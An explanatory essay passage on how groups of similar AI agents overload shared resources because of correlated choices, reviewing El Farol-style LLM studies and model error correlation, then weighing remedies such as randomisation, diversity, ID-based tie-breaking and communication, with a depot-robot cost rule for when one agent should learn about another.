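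*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested language models on a version of Arthur's El Farol problem. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit of a resource with only one or two units available. They could not communicate, but they knew the capacity and saw how many agents had requested a unit in recent rounds.

With four agents and two units, groups of larger models requested more units than were available in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would have done so in 31.25%. However, the larger and smaller models did not always have the same instructions or the same method of adding randomness, so size may not explain the difference. The models are also old, with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the larger ones.

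Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents acted at the same time because they reasoned similarly. Their measurements for groups of three with identical personalities point more to a shared bias. The correlations between these agents' choices were low, but most groups requested too often. Overload ranged from 25% of rounds when every agent was told to be cautious to 89% when every agent was told to be optimistic. If a resource can serve one request per round, three agents that each independently make a request 80% of the time will overload it in 90% of rounds. The study is therefore good evidence that similar agents can overload a resource, but weak evidence that correlation was the reason. Its groups were also too small to show what would happen with hundreds of agents.

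### Remedies and their limits

Robots that each draw a random number to decide where to go can avoid most crowding, as long as the probability leaves a safety margin. The random draw has to determine the action itself. Mori and Johnson found that flipping 15% of the agents' final decisions at random kept their choices more varied than making the model's text generation more random. But a random draw doesn't take need into account, so a robot with an almost empty battery may lose its place to one that could have waited. Randomising would also do harm in a task where all the robots have to make the same choice.

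Agents with different information, instructions or models are less likely to make the same mistake. In groups of eight playing the Flag Game, mixtures of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than either model alone when all the agents could see one another's answers. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

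*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions. In each set, all 15 models got the same questions wrong about 3% of the time, far more often than the average correlation between pairs of models would predict. The excess remained when the comparison included only one model from each provider's family. A single value of r can therefore make a group look safer than it is, because some situations mislead every member at once. Variety also has a drawback, since the more the robots differ, the less A can predict the others by examining itself.

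**Tie-breaking by identity.** The depot could number its robots and send 1 to 300 north and the rest south. This removes the variation completely if every robot follows the rule, and A needs to know only its own number. But the rule doesn't account for where robots are or how urgently they need to charge, and it wastes space when many of the first 300 are out on deliveries. Rotating the numbers would make the rule fairer but wouldn't solve these problems. Using identity to break ties can also hide duplicated work without preventing it. If the 18 agents had added their own numbers to the branch name, the names would not have clashed, but the agents might still have written the same code 18 times.

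Agents that can communicate could instead agree on who does what. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on shared rules, but notes that its success depends on the agents' instructions and motives and on how willing the model is to collaborate. Being able to talk to one another did not stop the agents from building so many compilers and ray tracers.

### When an agent needs to know another individually

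Robot A can test whether group-level understanding of B is enough by imagining a typical robot with the same role in B's place. If A would make the same decision, it does not need to know B individually. If the decision might change, learning about B is worthwhile when

chance that B differs in a way that matters × cost of assuming that it does not > cost of finding out

Suppose A and B are about to lift a fragile crate together, and there is a 2% chance that B has a faulty arm. If dropping the crate would waste an hour of work, A loses 72 seconds on average by assuming that B is typical. A should ask B about its arm if asking takes less than 72 seconds. If B is only one of 190 robots occupying bays, its arm makes no difference to A.

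B is most likely to pass this threshold in three situations:

- **Strong dependency:** A's next action depends closely on B's, as when they carry the crate. A needs to know what B is doing, but only until they put the crate down.
- **Unusual capability:** B can do something that few others can, or its failure would affect many others. If B is the only robot that can lift a fallen rack, A needs to know whether B is available, not how many robots are.
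- **Decisive information:** B knows something that would change A's decision, such as that the floor of the northern corridor is cracked.

Even if A and B are copies, A still needs one-to-one understanding of B in all of these cases, though it may have less to find out. A can usually recognise a strong dependency from its own job, and a directory can list unusual capabilities. Decisive information is harder to find because A may have no reason to suspect that B has it, and B may not realise that the information is important or that nobody else has it. Before closing the southern corridor and sending everyone north, the depot could therefore message all the robots and ask for a reply only from those that know a reason not to.
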